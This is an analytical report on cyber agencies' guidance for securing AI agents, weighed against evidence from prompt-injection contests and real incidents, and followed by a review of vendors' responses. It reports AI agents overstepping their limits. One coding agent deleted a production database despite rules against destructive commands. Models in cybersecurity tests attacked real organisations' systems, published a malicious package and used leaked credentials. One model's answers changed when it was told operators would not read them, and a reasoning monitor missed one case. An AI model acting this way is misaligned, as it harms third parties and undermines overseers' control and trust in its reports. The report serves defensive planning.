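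Attackers succeeded more often when they made repeated attempts. On a subset of the challenge, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a later competition that resembles the agencies' scenarios more closely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and the attackers tried to manipulate them through outside content without the user noticing. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5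 Pro.

A rate of 0.5% may look low enough to ignore, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of getting through; at 8.5%, ten attempts give a 59% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent. A skilled attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance, but some tasks may resist every attempt, and a company may notice the repeated emails before one succeeds. The rates also come from people who were trying to break the agent, so they don't measure how often an agent goes wrong on an ordinary message from a supplier.

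The gap between the best and worst models is seventeenfold, so an organisation's choice of model is a real but partial defence. In the 2025 contest, the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part. Other attacks are specific to one model, such as the 95 Gray Swan published that worked on the Qwen model but on no closed-source model. The competition's success rates compare models, so a company can't use them to estimate how much it would gain by adding an input filter or removing a permission.

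Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer current, and newer models may well do better. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026 with British and American government institutes and the major developers. The scenarios involved irreversible harm, such as destroyed data and unintended payments. Reflection, which developed the Beam model, and other labs were also sponsoring a three-week contest against production agent harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory, permissions and limits. Companies probably wouldn't pay for this if they thought they had solved the problem. CyberScoop noted in May that some admit it may never be solved.

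This evidence supports the step in the procurement scenario that might seem far-fetched, where the agent obeys a planted request. Agents obey such requests often enough that a company should plan for it. The competitions don't measure how often criminals try to plant them.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

One week before the guidance came out, a coding agent caused serious damage with no attacker involved. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was being used at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane reported that the agent deleted the company's live database and all its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates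 the incident to 24 April 2026.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The agent made the deletion call with an access token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

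The model's choice was bad, but Crane gave more weight to the systems around it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* lists other causes: Railway's interface let one call wipe a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the tokens had broad permissions across environments. A careless employee with the same token could also have wiped the database and its backups.

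This incident therefore supports three of the agencies' categories. The token's access was a privilege failure, the missing confirmation and badly placed backups were design failures, and the unrequested deletion was a behaviour failure. Privilege seems the most important, because an agent confined to staging could have made the same bad choice without affecting the customers' data.

The incident also shows a weakness in the "only low-risk tasks" limit. Even a cautious manager would call routine work in a test environment low-risk, so PocketOS could have followed the limit and still lost its database. The agencies' warning against broad access would have helped much more, but only if the company knew what access its agent had.

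A smaller lesson, about accountability, is that a model's explanation of its action can be convincing without being a record of what caused it. Crane wrote in the subtitle that the agent "confessed in writing", but The Verge advised readers to be sceptical because some of the details came from the chatbot itself. Railway's record of the call would be better evidence of what happened, though it couldn't show why.

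### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more detailed evidence on behaviour. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, it added a fourth incident and published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

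All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its released products, which is normal for such tests.

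The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that a user at the fictional target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public package repository. It opened an account with a disposable email address and published malicious code under that name. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

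Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic attributes these actions to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that it had reached the real internet, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Both faults belong in the agencies' behaviour category, while the open connection and missing scope are failures of design and configuration. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

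The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic also measured how often such incidents occurred, while the guidance gives no count. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three incidents comprising six runs, or roughly one run in 23,500, but missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no further cases of similar severity. Such behaviour was therefore rare even in tests that asked for hacking. But the ratio is not a reliable estimate of the risk in an office, where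 the tasks are milder and the safeguards are normally on, and where one agent may run for months with access to valuable systems.

One of Anthropic's experiments helps explain how an agent can ignore a written rule, as the PocketOS agent did. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 near the points where it had taken harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system its task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Instructions evidently have some effect, but it weakens quickly as the model keeps working. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

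None of this is good evidence for structural risk. Each run involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The closest match is the PyPI package, which worked much like the "squatting" that the agencies list as a structural risk. The agencies worry about attackers who squat on a name to catch agents, but in this incident an agent squatted on the name and caught automated scanners. Errors could plausibly cascade through a group of agents, as the agencies describe, but no documented case yet shows this as clearly as PocketOS shows privilege risk.

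### Do models behave differently under test?

The agencies write that agents may change their behaviour "when evaluations are underway". If an agent behaves well in tests and badly in use, a company that relies on test results will give it too much authority. Anthropic ran relevant experiments, but the results don't fully match the agencies' description.

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, adding signs in some runs that the outside systems were real and in others that they were simulated. When they restarted it just before it had committed to uploading the package, signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs regardless of which signs it saw.

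Mythos 5 changed course only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it still looked for a simulated way to upload it. Opus 4.7 responded more to signs of whether the attack was authorised, and it went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

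Hints about whether a situation was real strongly affected what Mythos 5 wrote but had little effect on what it did. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the agencies' claim, that a model behaves well when it detects a test. Another result is closer to what the agencies describe. The researchers paused the transcript and asked the model whether it was causing real harm. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that the operators would not read the reply. Anthropic does not consider this effect large, but it suggests that a model's answers depend partly on who will see them.

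In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is unclear from this whether they would have held back on a real network, and making the test realistic enough to find out would risk real damage. This lends some support to the agencies' remark that current gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave this badly.

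These findings warrant some caution because Anthropic examined its own models, relied heavily on other language models to grade the results, and studied only a few incidents in depth. The research organisation METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

The same investigation is also the best evidence for accountability risk. In July Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote about themselves. Anthropic misjudged the cause at first even though it had complete transcripts and tools for examining the models' internal activity, and an ordinary customer would have much less to work with.

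Automated monitoring had a similar problem. When Anthropic tested its safeguards against the three main incidents, it found that a monitor reviewing the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. The filters in Claude Code's auto mode, a product setting for autonomous work, would have stopped two of the three incidents.

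### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly through one of the exchange's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). In September, a second engineer interviewed for a job at a fake company and downloaded malware disguised as a coding test.

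On 20 October, the attackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to take control of the systems of two wallet developers, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes and kept taking other currencies for almost four hours. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

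This looks like the procurement scenario at a much larger scale. The attackers started from a machine that did not directly control the wallets and used a trusted internal tool to reach people who did. If the tool acted on its own higher privileges, it was a confused deputy, and the theft is strong evidence for privilege risk. But Reuters describes the tool only as "an internal AI tool". It might have been an agent with access to other employees' machines or a chatbot that helped the attackers find their way around the network.

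Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the hack. He listed the others as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. The deployment permission would have been dangerous whether a person, a script or an agent held it, so even this case supports the old advice about least privilege more strongly than any conclusion about agents.

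## The safeguards the agencies want before agents get more authority

The safeguards in the guidance make most sense assuming that attackers will sometimes fool an agent's model. Britain's NCSC had taken that view in December 2025, when *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advised limiting the impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix. An organisation that wants to give an agent more authority therefore needs checks that still work when the model is wrong.

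### One payment, six checks

Suppose a company's invoice agent receives an $18,000 invoice by email from a supplier the company has paid for years, and the email asks for payment into a new bank account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend the checks below in separate parts of the guidance, and a payment system would probably run them in roughly this order.

The system first checks which agent is making a request. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys or certificate, and the company should keep a registry of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. This stops a program from impersonating the invoice agent, but it doesn't help if a malicious email has misled the real invoice agent, because its keys are still valid. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code, but that check would miss a hidden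 instruction too, because the instruction doesn't change the code.

Next, the agent needs a credential for the bank connection. The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, each limited to the exact operation and expiring when the job is done. A credential that covers one payment and lasts five minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day. The token the coding agent found at PocketOS would have been harmless if it had been this narrow. The weak point is the service that issues the credentials, because a manipulated agent can still get one if the service grants requests from any registered agent.

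A separate policy service then decides whether the agent may make this particular payment. The agencies want a central "policy decision point" to check identity and authority for every request. This would have prevented the failure of their ticket-sorting agent, whose permissions the company checked only at start-up. A sensible rule would hold the payment if the account differs from the one in the supplier's record. But the service depends on accurate data, so if the attacker persuaded someone to change the record last week, the account will match and the payment will go through.

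Australia has since recommended a stricter version of this check. Under ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026), an agent's tool call should fall within both the access of the user who asked for it and the agent's own authorisation for the task. In the agencies' patching scenario, this would stop an employee who isn't allowed to delete firewall logs from getting the agent to delete them. This is a more direct remedy for a confused deputy than anything in the May guidance. The check is harder to apply to the invoice agent, because an outsider's email started the task and the supplier has no internal permissions to compare.

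The payment now waits for a person in the accounts department. A good reviewer would notice the new bank details and phone the supplier on a number already on file. ASD added a similar control in September, asking staff to verify a requester through a trusted channel before changing banking details or making a payment. Human approval can stop a payment that is technically valid but fraudulent. It fails if the reviewer sees only a summary that omits the change of account, or approves the payment without reading it.

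The log should record the request, the policy decision, the approval and the result. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and they want a person to review any request to delete them. A log helps the company find out what happened and look for other payments to the same account, but it doesn't stop the payment. The log can also mislead an investigator, as in the procurement scenario.

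Rollback is the weakest check in this case. The agencies recommend being able to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", which may prevent the next bad payment but doesn't recover the $18,000. The company could hold payments until the end of the day so it has time to cancel them. Data is easier to restore if the backups survive. ASD now recommends backups that nobody can alter or delete during their retention period, with a separate login for administrators.

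Only the policy rule and the reviewer check whether the bank account is right. A company that spends heavily on cryptographic identity but little on those two would still be exposed to ordinary invoice fraud.

### Who decides when a person must approve

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agentic system, to decide when an action needs human approval. If the invoice agent could decide which of its own payments needed approval, an attacker's email could describe a payment as routine, and the reviewer would never see that payment.

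The rule also has to be enforced somewhere the model can't override it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret. By contrast, a payment service that refuses to act without a signed approval would block an unapproved payment even if the model ignored its instructions.

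The rule only prevents an agent from waiving an approval. An agent can still ask for more help than the operator requires, and the agencies want it to stop and escalate to a person when it is uncertain.

Automated reviewers are a harder case. In some products, a second model checks each action and decides whether it can go ahead, and the agencies recommend a "secondary agent" to check new tasks against policy. An operator who chooses the reviewer and sets its limits has arguably decided in advance which actions a person will see, but a model still makes that decision for each action. The safest way to reconcile the two recommendations is to let the second model block actions or send more of them to a person, while fixed rules require human approval for high-impact ones.

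### Separating the roles

The agencies suggest dividing the work among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", but do not define them. In the payment example, the reader would open the email and extract the details, the orchestrator would plan the steps, and the actuator would send the payment without receiving the email. The reader would have the most contact with outsiders but no access to the bank.

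This works only if the handoffs are tightly limited, because a paragraph of free text from the reader can carry a hidden instruction. Restricting the reader to passing on an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount blocks most such instructions, though the amount may still be wrong. ASD's September changes add a related rule that material an agent retrieves from outside should remain untrusted even after filtering, and should never be able to change permissions or approval requirements.

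The agencies want agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action is taken, which works best if the agents fail independently. Suppose each of two checking agents misses 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad payments get past both. If both use the same model and read the same invoice, they may make the same mistakes, and close to 10% could still get through. The guidance does not require the agents to use different models or sources of information, so a company could follow the recommendation and gain very little.

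An agent might also get around the separation by delegating a task to a more privileged agent. The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and would let them delegate without specific approval only if the delegation expires and the system records who granted it.

### Widening the role in stages

Graduated autonomy means widening an agent's access and independence in steps. The invoice agent would move from matching invoices to preparing payments and then to releasing small ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want continuous evaluation to govern both increases and reductions in autonomy. They also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

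They give no pass mark for promotion. One way to set one is to choose a tolerable error rate p and ask how many payments in a row without an error would make a higher rate unlikely. At 95% confidence, the number n satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly n = 3/p

To test the agent against a limit of one error per 1,000 payments, the company would need about 3,000 error-free payments. At 40 a day, that would take 75 working days, which seems a reasonable trial before letting the agent release small payments.

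The calculation assumes that future payments resemble past ones. An attacker can wait until the agent has been given more authority, so months of processing genuine invoices provide little evidence of how it would handle a fraudulent one. A new model or tool also weakens the earlier evidence, and the agencies ask for evaluations that vary the models, tools and access. A company that changes its model every two months might never complete the 75-day trial on a single model.

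Australia's later advice supports the reading that organisations should give agents more authority in stages. On 24 July, ASD (2026) recommended that they start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". On 11 August, ASD (2026) gave individuals stricter advice, telling them to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to keep a person reviewing and approving agents' actions. The difference makes sense if organisations have policy services and security staff, which a person using an agent at home lacks.

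### The cost of approval

Human review is expensive at the speed agents work. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing everything takes

400 × 3 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours.

At three minutes each, reviewing all 400 actions would occupy two and a half people for an eight-hour day, which could easily cancel the saving from using the agent. Reviewing only the riskiest 5%, or 20 actions, would take one person an hour. If the company wanted all 400 reviewed in that hour, the reviewer would have nine seconds for each.

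Reviewing only the higher-risk actions leaves 380 a day without prior review, so this arrangement depends on how well the company ranks its actions by risk. The agencies' three factors (impact, likelihood and reversibility) are a reasonable basis for the ranking. Changing a bank account should rank near the top and reading a purchase order near the bottom. The ranking will miss some cases, such as a series of small actions that do harm only in combination.

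### How well people review agents' actions

The best available measurements suggest that people review requests poorly when they receive many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the company's coding agent without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

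These figures can be combined with the 400-action example. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 and 5% among the remaining 350, with the harmful ones spread evenly through the day. The average is then

(50 × 17% + 350 × 5%) / 400 = 6.5%.

A reviewer who sees only the riskiest 20 actions still catches 17% of the harmful ones among them. The one-hour review therefore catches more than the 20-hour one if the ranking places at least 38% of the harmful actions in the top 5%. The comparison is rough, because three careful minutes should catch more than a quick click, and a company could split the full review among several people. Even so, asking for more approvals can plausibly reduce protection, and a 17% catch rate is too low to rely on for anything serious.

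Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a human approve every prompt as well would have added almost nothing. That result deserves some caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product while arguing for a new default, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. In real use, developers approved 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that developers were careless.

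People without a software background did better in Yan's experiment, though still not well. The 34 participants who had to approve every action supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. They approved 40.3% of those seven. About a third agreed to let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet or read private messages. Nothing real was at stake, and approving an extra action was not always a mistake, since some were helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

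Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed each action individually. This counts against company approval policies that leave most categories at "ask", because a "never" rule would have stopped the action without relying on anyone's attention.

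Reports of actual damage support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts 105 in which problems with user review contributed to the damage. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For instance, a user who approves a harmless-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports can't measure how often review works, because people don't report the cases where it prevented damage.

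Better prompts might help. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and the study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Asking people to review plans may also be more useful than asking them to approve single commands. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users were reading the plans.

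A company can also test its reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. The paper also recommends that reviewers not benefit from the work they approve or have targets that reward speed. In the accounts department, this would mean occasionally adding a fake change of bank details to the queue and never paying staff by the number of invoices they clear.

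Attackers can exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on anticipated attacks that would wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The problem also grows with the number of agents, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation". Review can become a formality long before anything visibly fails.

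### What products offered by late 2026

Many of the basic controls were already on sale or built into products. According to Yan, Claude Code had rules to allow, deny or require approval for particular tools, commands and web domains, as well as sandboxing and centrally managed policies. OpenAI's Codex, a competing coding agent, combined approval settings with a sandbox in the operating system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator required confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and close supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents could hand an action back to a person to edit before it ran.

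Identity controls were also becoming available. In September, Jadhav (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* on a platform that controls agents' identity, authority and access while they run, with optional hardware monitoring. Ordinary cloud software already uses short-lived credentials and central policy checks, so these recommendations were probably among the easier ones to follow.

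Users don't always use the controls they have. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August, partly because users were approving actions out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing, a form of isolation, "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Even with automated review, Anthropic still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

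Identifying agents across organisations remained difficult. A company can issue keys to its own agents fairly easily, but it also has to decide whether to trust a supplier's agents. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that even the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies in August.

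An agent with a valid identity and tight permissions may also find another way to reach its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal, and can exceed the scope of a task without breaking any permission rule. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt, which a rule covering only the internal drive would have allowed.

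Large logs are still hard to use. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each produces 50 lines, skimming the resulting 20,000 lines at one per second takes more than five and a half hours. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend combining human review with automated analysis, and checking agents' reports against system logs. Software can easily find a payment above a limit, but it has much more trouble finding one that is wrong only because of something in an email three steps earlier. A language model that reads the logs may also read instructions an attacker has hidden in them.

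Evaluation was probably the hardest problem, and graduated autonomy depends on it. The agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter a test's result and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows both progress and the remaining difficulty. Apollo attacked the auto mode classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret is good practice because it shows the improvement was more than memorising the test.

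Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, which the attackers had optimised against an older model. A determined attacker would adapt to the newer models. The result is better evidence for using the product than for letting it make large payments without human involvement.

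### How far the standards have come

The agencies advised caution until standards mature, and by December 2026 those for agents were still mostly drafts and preliminary work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February to develop standards for agents' security, identity and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury described planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors, and a separate NIST concept paper on agent identity and authorisation.

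Identity received the most attention after that. Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in an August NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) followed with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on 27 October. Companies can use the principles to design products, but they can't certify products against either publication. NIST (2026) did finish one directly useful document in September, its final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These apply to online access in general and would help with stolen agent credentials.

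On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms would make test results easier to compare, but they wouldn't establish how good a result has to be. A fixed pass mark might also soon be outdated. Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* reports that NIST favours continuous testing and updating over a "one and done" approach.

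The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, had a list for agents before the guidance came out. The agencies include this list, *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, in their further reading. But in the main text they cite OWASP's older list for language models and say that existing frameworks focus on those models' weaknesses, which understates what was already available. The newer list is useful for thinking through what could go wrong, but it isn't a certification that a product has dealt with those risks.

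Australia made the most concrete progress, publishing two pieces of advice on agent harnesses, the software around a model. The first, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 13 July, was largely about using AI for cyber defence. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate argued that a good harness with a mid-tier model can achieve results comparable to those of the most advanced models. A company assessing risk therefore can't judge an agent's capabilities from the model alone.

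The second, which ASD's ACSC had announced by 16 September, covers how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. It adds to the May guidance by focusing on the harness, where an operator can enforce limits without retraining the model. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that view and the directorate's call for harness controls. The United Nations University's July report, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), also treats the harness as a layer of both governance and engineering.

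The September edition of Australia's Information Security Manual turned many of these ideas into numbered controls. ASD recommends a unique identity for each agent and a register that lists its owner, purpose, credentials, tools and permissions. Software should use short-lived credentials where possible and should not share them between testing and live systems. The manual also recommends centrally logging every tool call, external request and output in enough detail to support an investigation.

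The same edition tightened an older control on approval. ASD had asked organisations to flag actions they defined as risky. It now recommends requiring human approval before any "sensitive or high-impact" action, which gives organisations less freedom to avoid the control by defining risk narrowly. An auditor can check whether the register exists and whether the approval step works. The September changes don't specify what test result would justify moving an agent to the next stage, so each organisation still has to choose its own.

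## How security vendors and industry analysts responded

Security vendors generally welcomed the guidance. Many of the safeguards it recommends, such as identity software, access controls and monitoring, are available as products. It also recommends limiting agentic AI to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which nobody can sell as a product, and a company that follows this limit strictly will probably need fewer of the others. None of the vendors that wrote about the guidance at length argued openly against the limit. Most left it out, and those that mentioned low-risk tasks described them as a place to start.

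A vendor's blog post is evidence of what the company wanted customers to take from the guidance, but it doesn't show whether the company's product works. The guidance is public, so anyone can check whether the vendors described it accurately.

### Identity and access vendors

Token Security, which sells identity controls for software agents, responded on 5 May, four days after the guidance was published. In *CISA Releases Guidance to Help Organizations Secure Agentic AI* (2026), it argued that all five of the agencies' risk categories are at root "an identity and intent problem". That fairly describes the procurement scenario, but not the structural one, where every agent could have a valid identity and a legitimate task. Adding "intent" makes the claim hard to refute, since almost any failure departs from what somebody intended.

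Token Security also wrongly told readers that the agencies had called identity management their "most specific, technically actionable recommendation". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote that identity is "every bit as important as privilege", and they recommend managing it alongside testing, isolation, monitoring and human approval. Token's practical advice was better than its summary. It told readers to find out what their agents can access, give each agent a verified identity and enforce least privilege.

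Radiant Logic, which sells software that brings together an organisation's identity records, wrote in *Five Eyes on Agentic AI* that the agencies had quietly endorsed "a federated registry of agent identities" as the starting point for a secure design. The agencies recommend a trusted registry, but they never call it "federated" or a starting point, and they address that passage mainly to developers. Radiant Logic also called the registry a "present requirement", although the guidance is voluntary.

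To its credit, Radiant Logic reported the advice to begin with low-risk tasks and to put containment ahead of efficiency, and called this caution reasonable. It then warned security teams not to read the advice as "permission to slow down", and argued that they should invest in identity now so that the controls are ready when the business demands more agents. Building controls before deploying agents is sensible, but a team that took the word "only" in the guidance seriously would read it as something very close to permission to slow down.

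The vendors also disagreed about whether an agent can be managed like a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Most large companies already manage thousands of these accounts. *Agentic AI Now Requires Privileged Identity Controls*, from the data-security company Kiteworks, cited a press report that the agencies wanted governance "similar to high-risk service accounts", a phrase that does not appear in the guidance. Radiant Logic argued that agents can't be managed this way because their goals are too loosely specified and they can fail in too many ways. A buyer could extend an existing system if agents can be managed like service accounts, but might otherwise need a new product. The guidance gives each side some support, because the agencies want organisations to handle AI within their established security frameworks but warn that rules designed for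 people don't always work for agents.

Later responses mentioned the guidance more in passing. On 28 May, Imprivata (2026), an access-management company, cited it as a sign that governments now treat AI as a cybersecurity and national security matter. *Who's inside your network?*, published on 30 July by Graham (2026), Okta's security chief for Asia and the Pacific, grouped it with the agency heads' June statement and changes to Australia's security manual. Graham argued that they all raise the question of who or what may do what inside an organisation, and added that this "isn't about slowing innovation". He also cited an industry estimate that non-human identities outnumber human ones by as much as 45 to 1 in some companies. Those identities include ordinary applications and machines, so the figure gives even a company with no agents a reason to buy identity software.

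Identity vendors could draw largely on the guidance itself, which contains a lot of advice on identity. But they were wrong to treat identity controls as sufficient, because an agent with valid credentials can still obey a malicious email.

### Network and cloud security vendors

Xage, which sells zero-trust access controls, matched the advice to its products the most literally. Its *Before AI Agents Capture the Keys to the Enterprise* ends with a table that pairs ten recommendations with features of its software. Some of the pairs are close; for example, Xage offers short-lived credentials for each agent session, much as the agencies recommend.

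Xage's features match some of the agencies' other recommendations less closely. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for studying how the parts of a system could interact to cause harm. For this, Xage lists access controls and logs that could help with the risks the analysis finds, but the customer would still have to do the analysis. Xage also promises a "jailbreak-proof defense" that checks an agent's actions against policy, but this check would miss a fraudulent payment that the policy allows.

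The table omits the low-risk limit and the advice to consider doing without an agent. Xage repeated the agencies' warning against broad access to sensitive data and critical systems, but in the same post it cited the consultancy Capgemini's estimate that agents could generate up to $450 billion in economic value by 2028, partly through their use in "high-impact workflows". The strict reading would keep agents out of those workflows. Xage did not address the conflict, and it described the opportunity as making AI secure enough to scale, "not to slow AI down".

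Zscaler, a network and cloud security company, came closest to fully describing the guidance as advice to adopt agents in stages. In *The Agentic Wave*, it told customers to start with low-risk internal tasks to "earn" the right to move to customer-facing or sensitive ones. The agencies recommend increasing access in steps, but they don't name sensitive operations as the goal. Zscaler also wrote that agents must fit into Australia's "Modern Defensible Architecture", which the guidance mentions only in its list of further reading.

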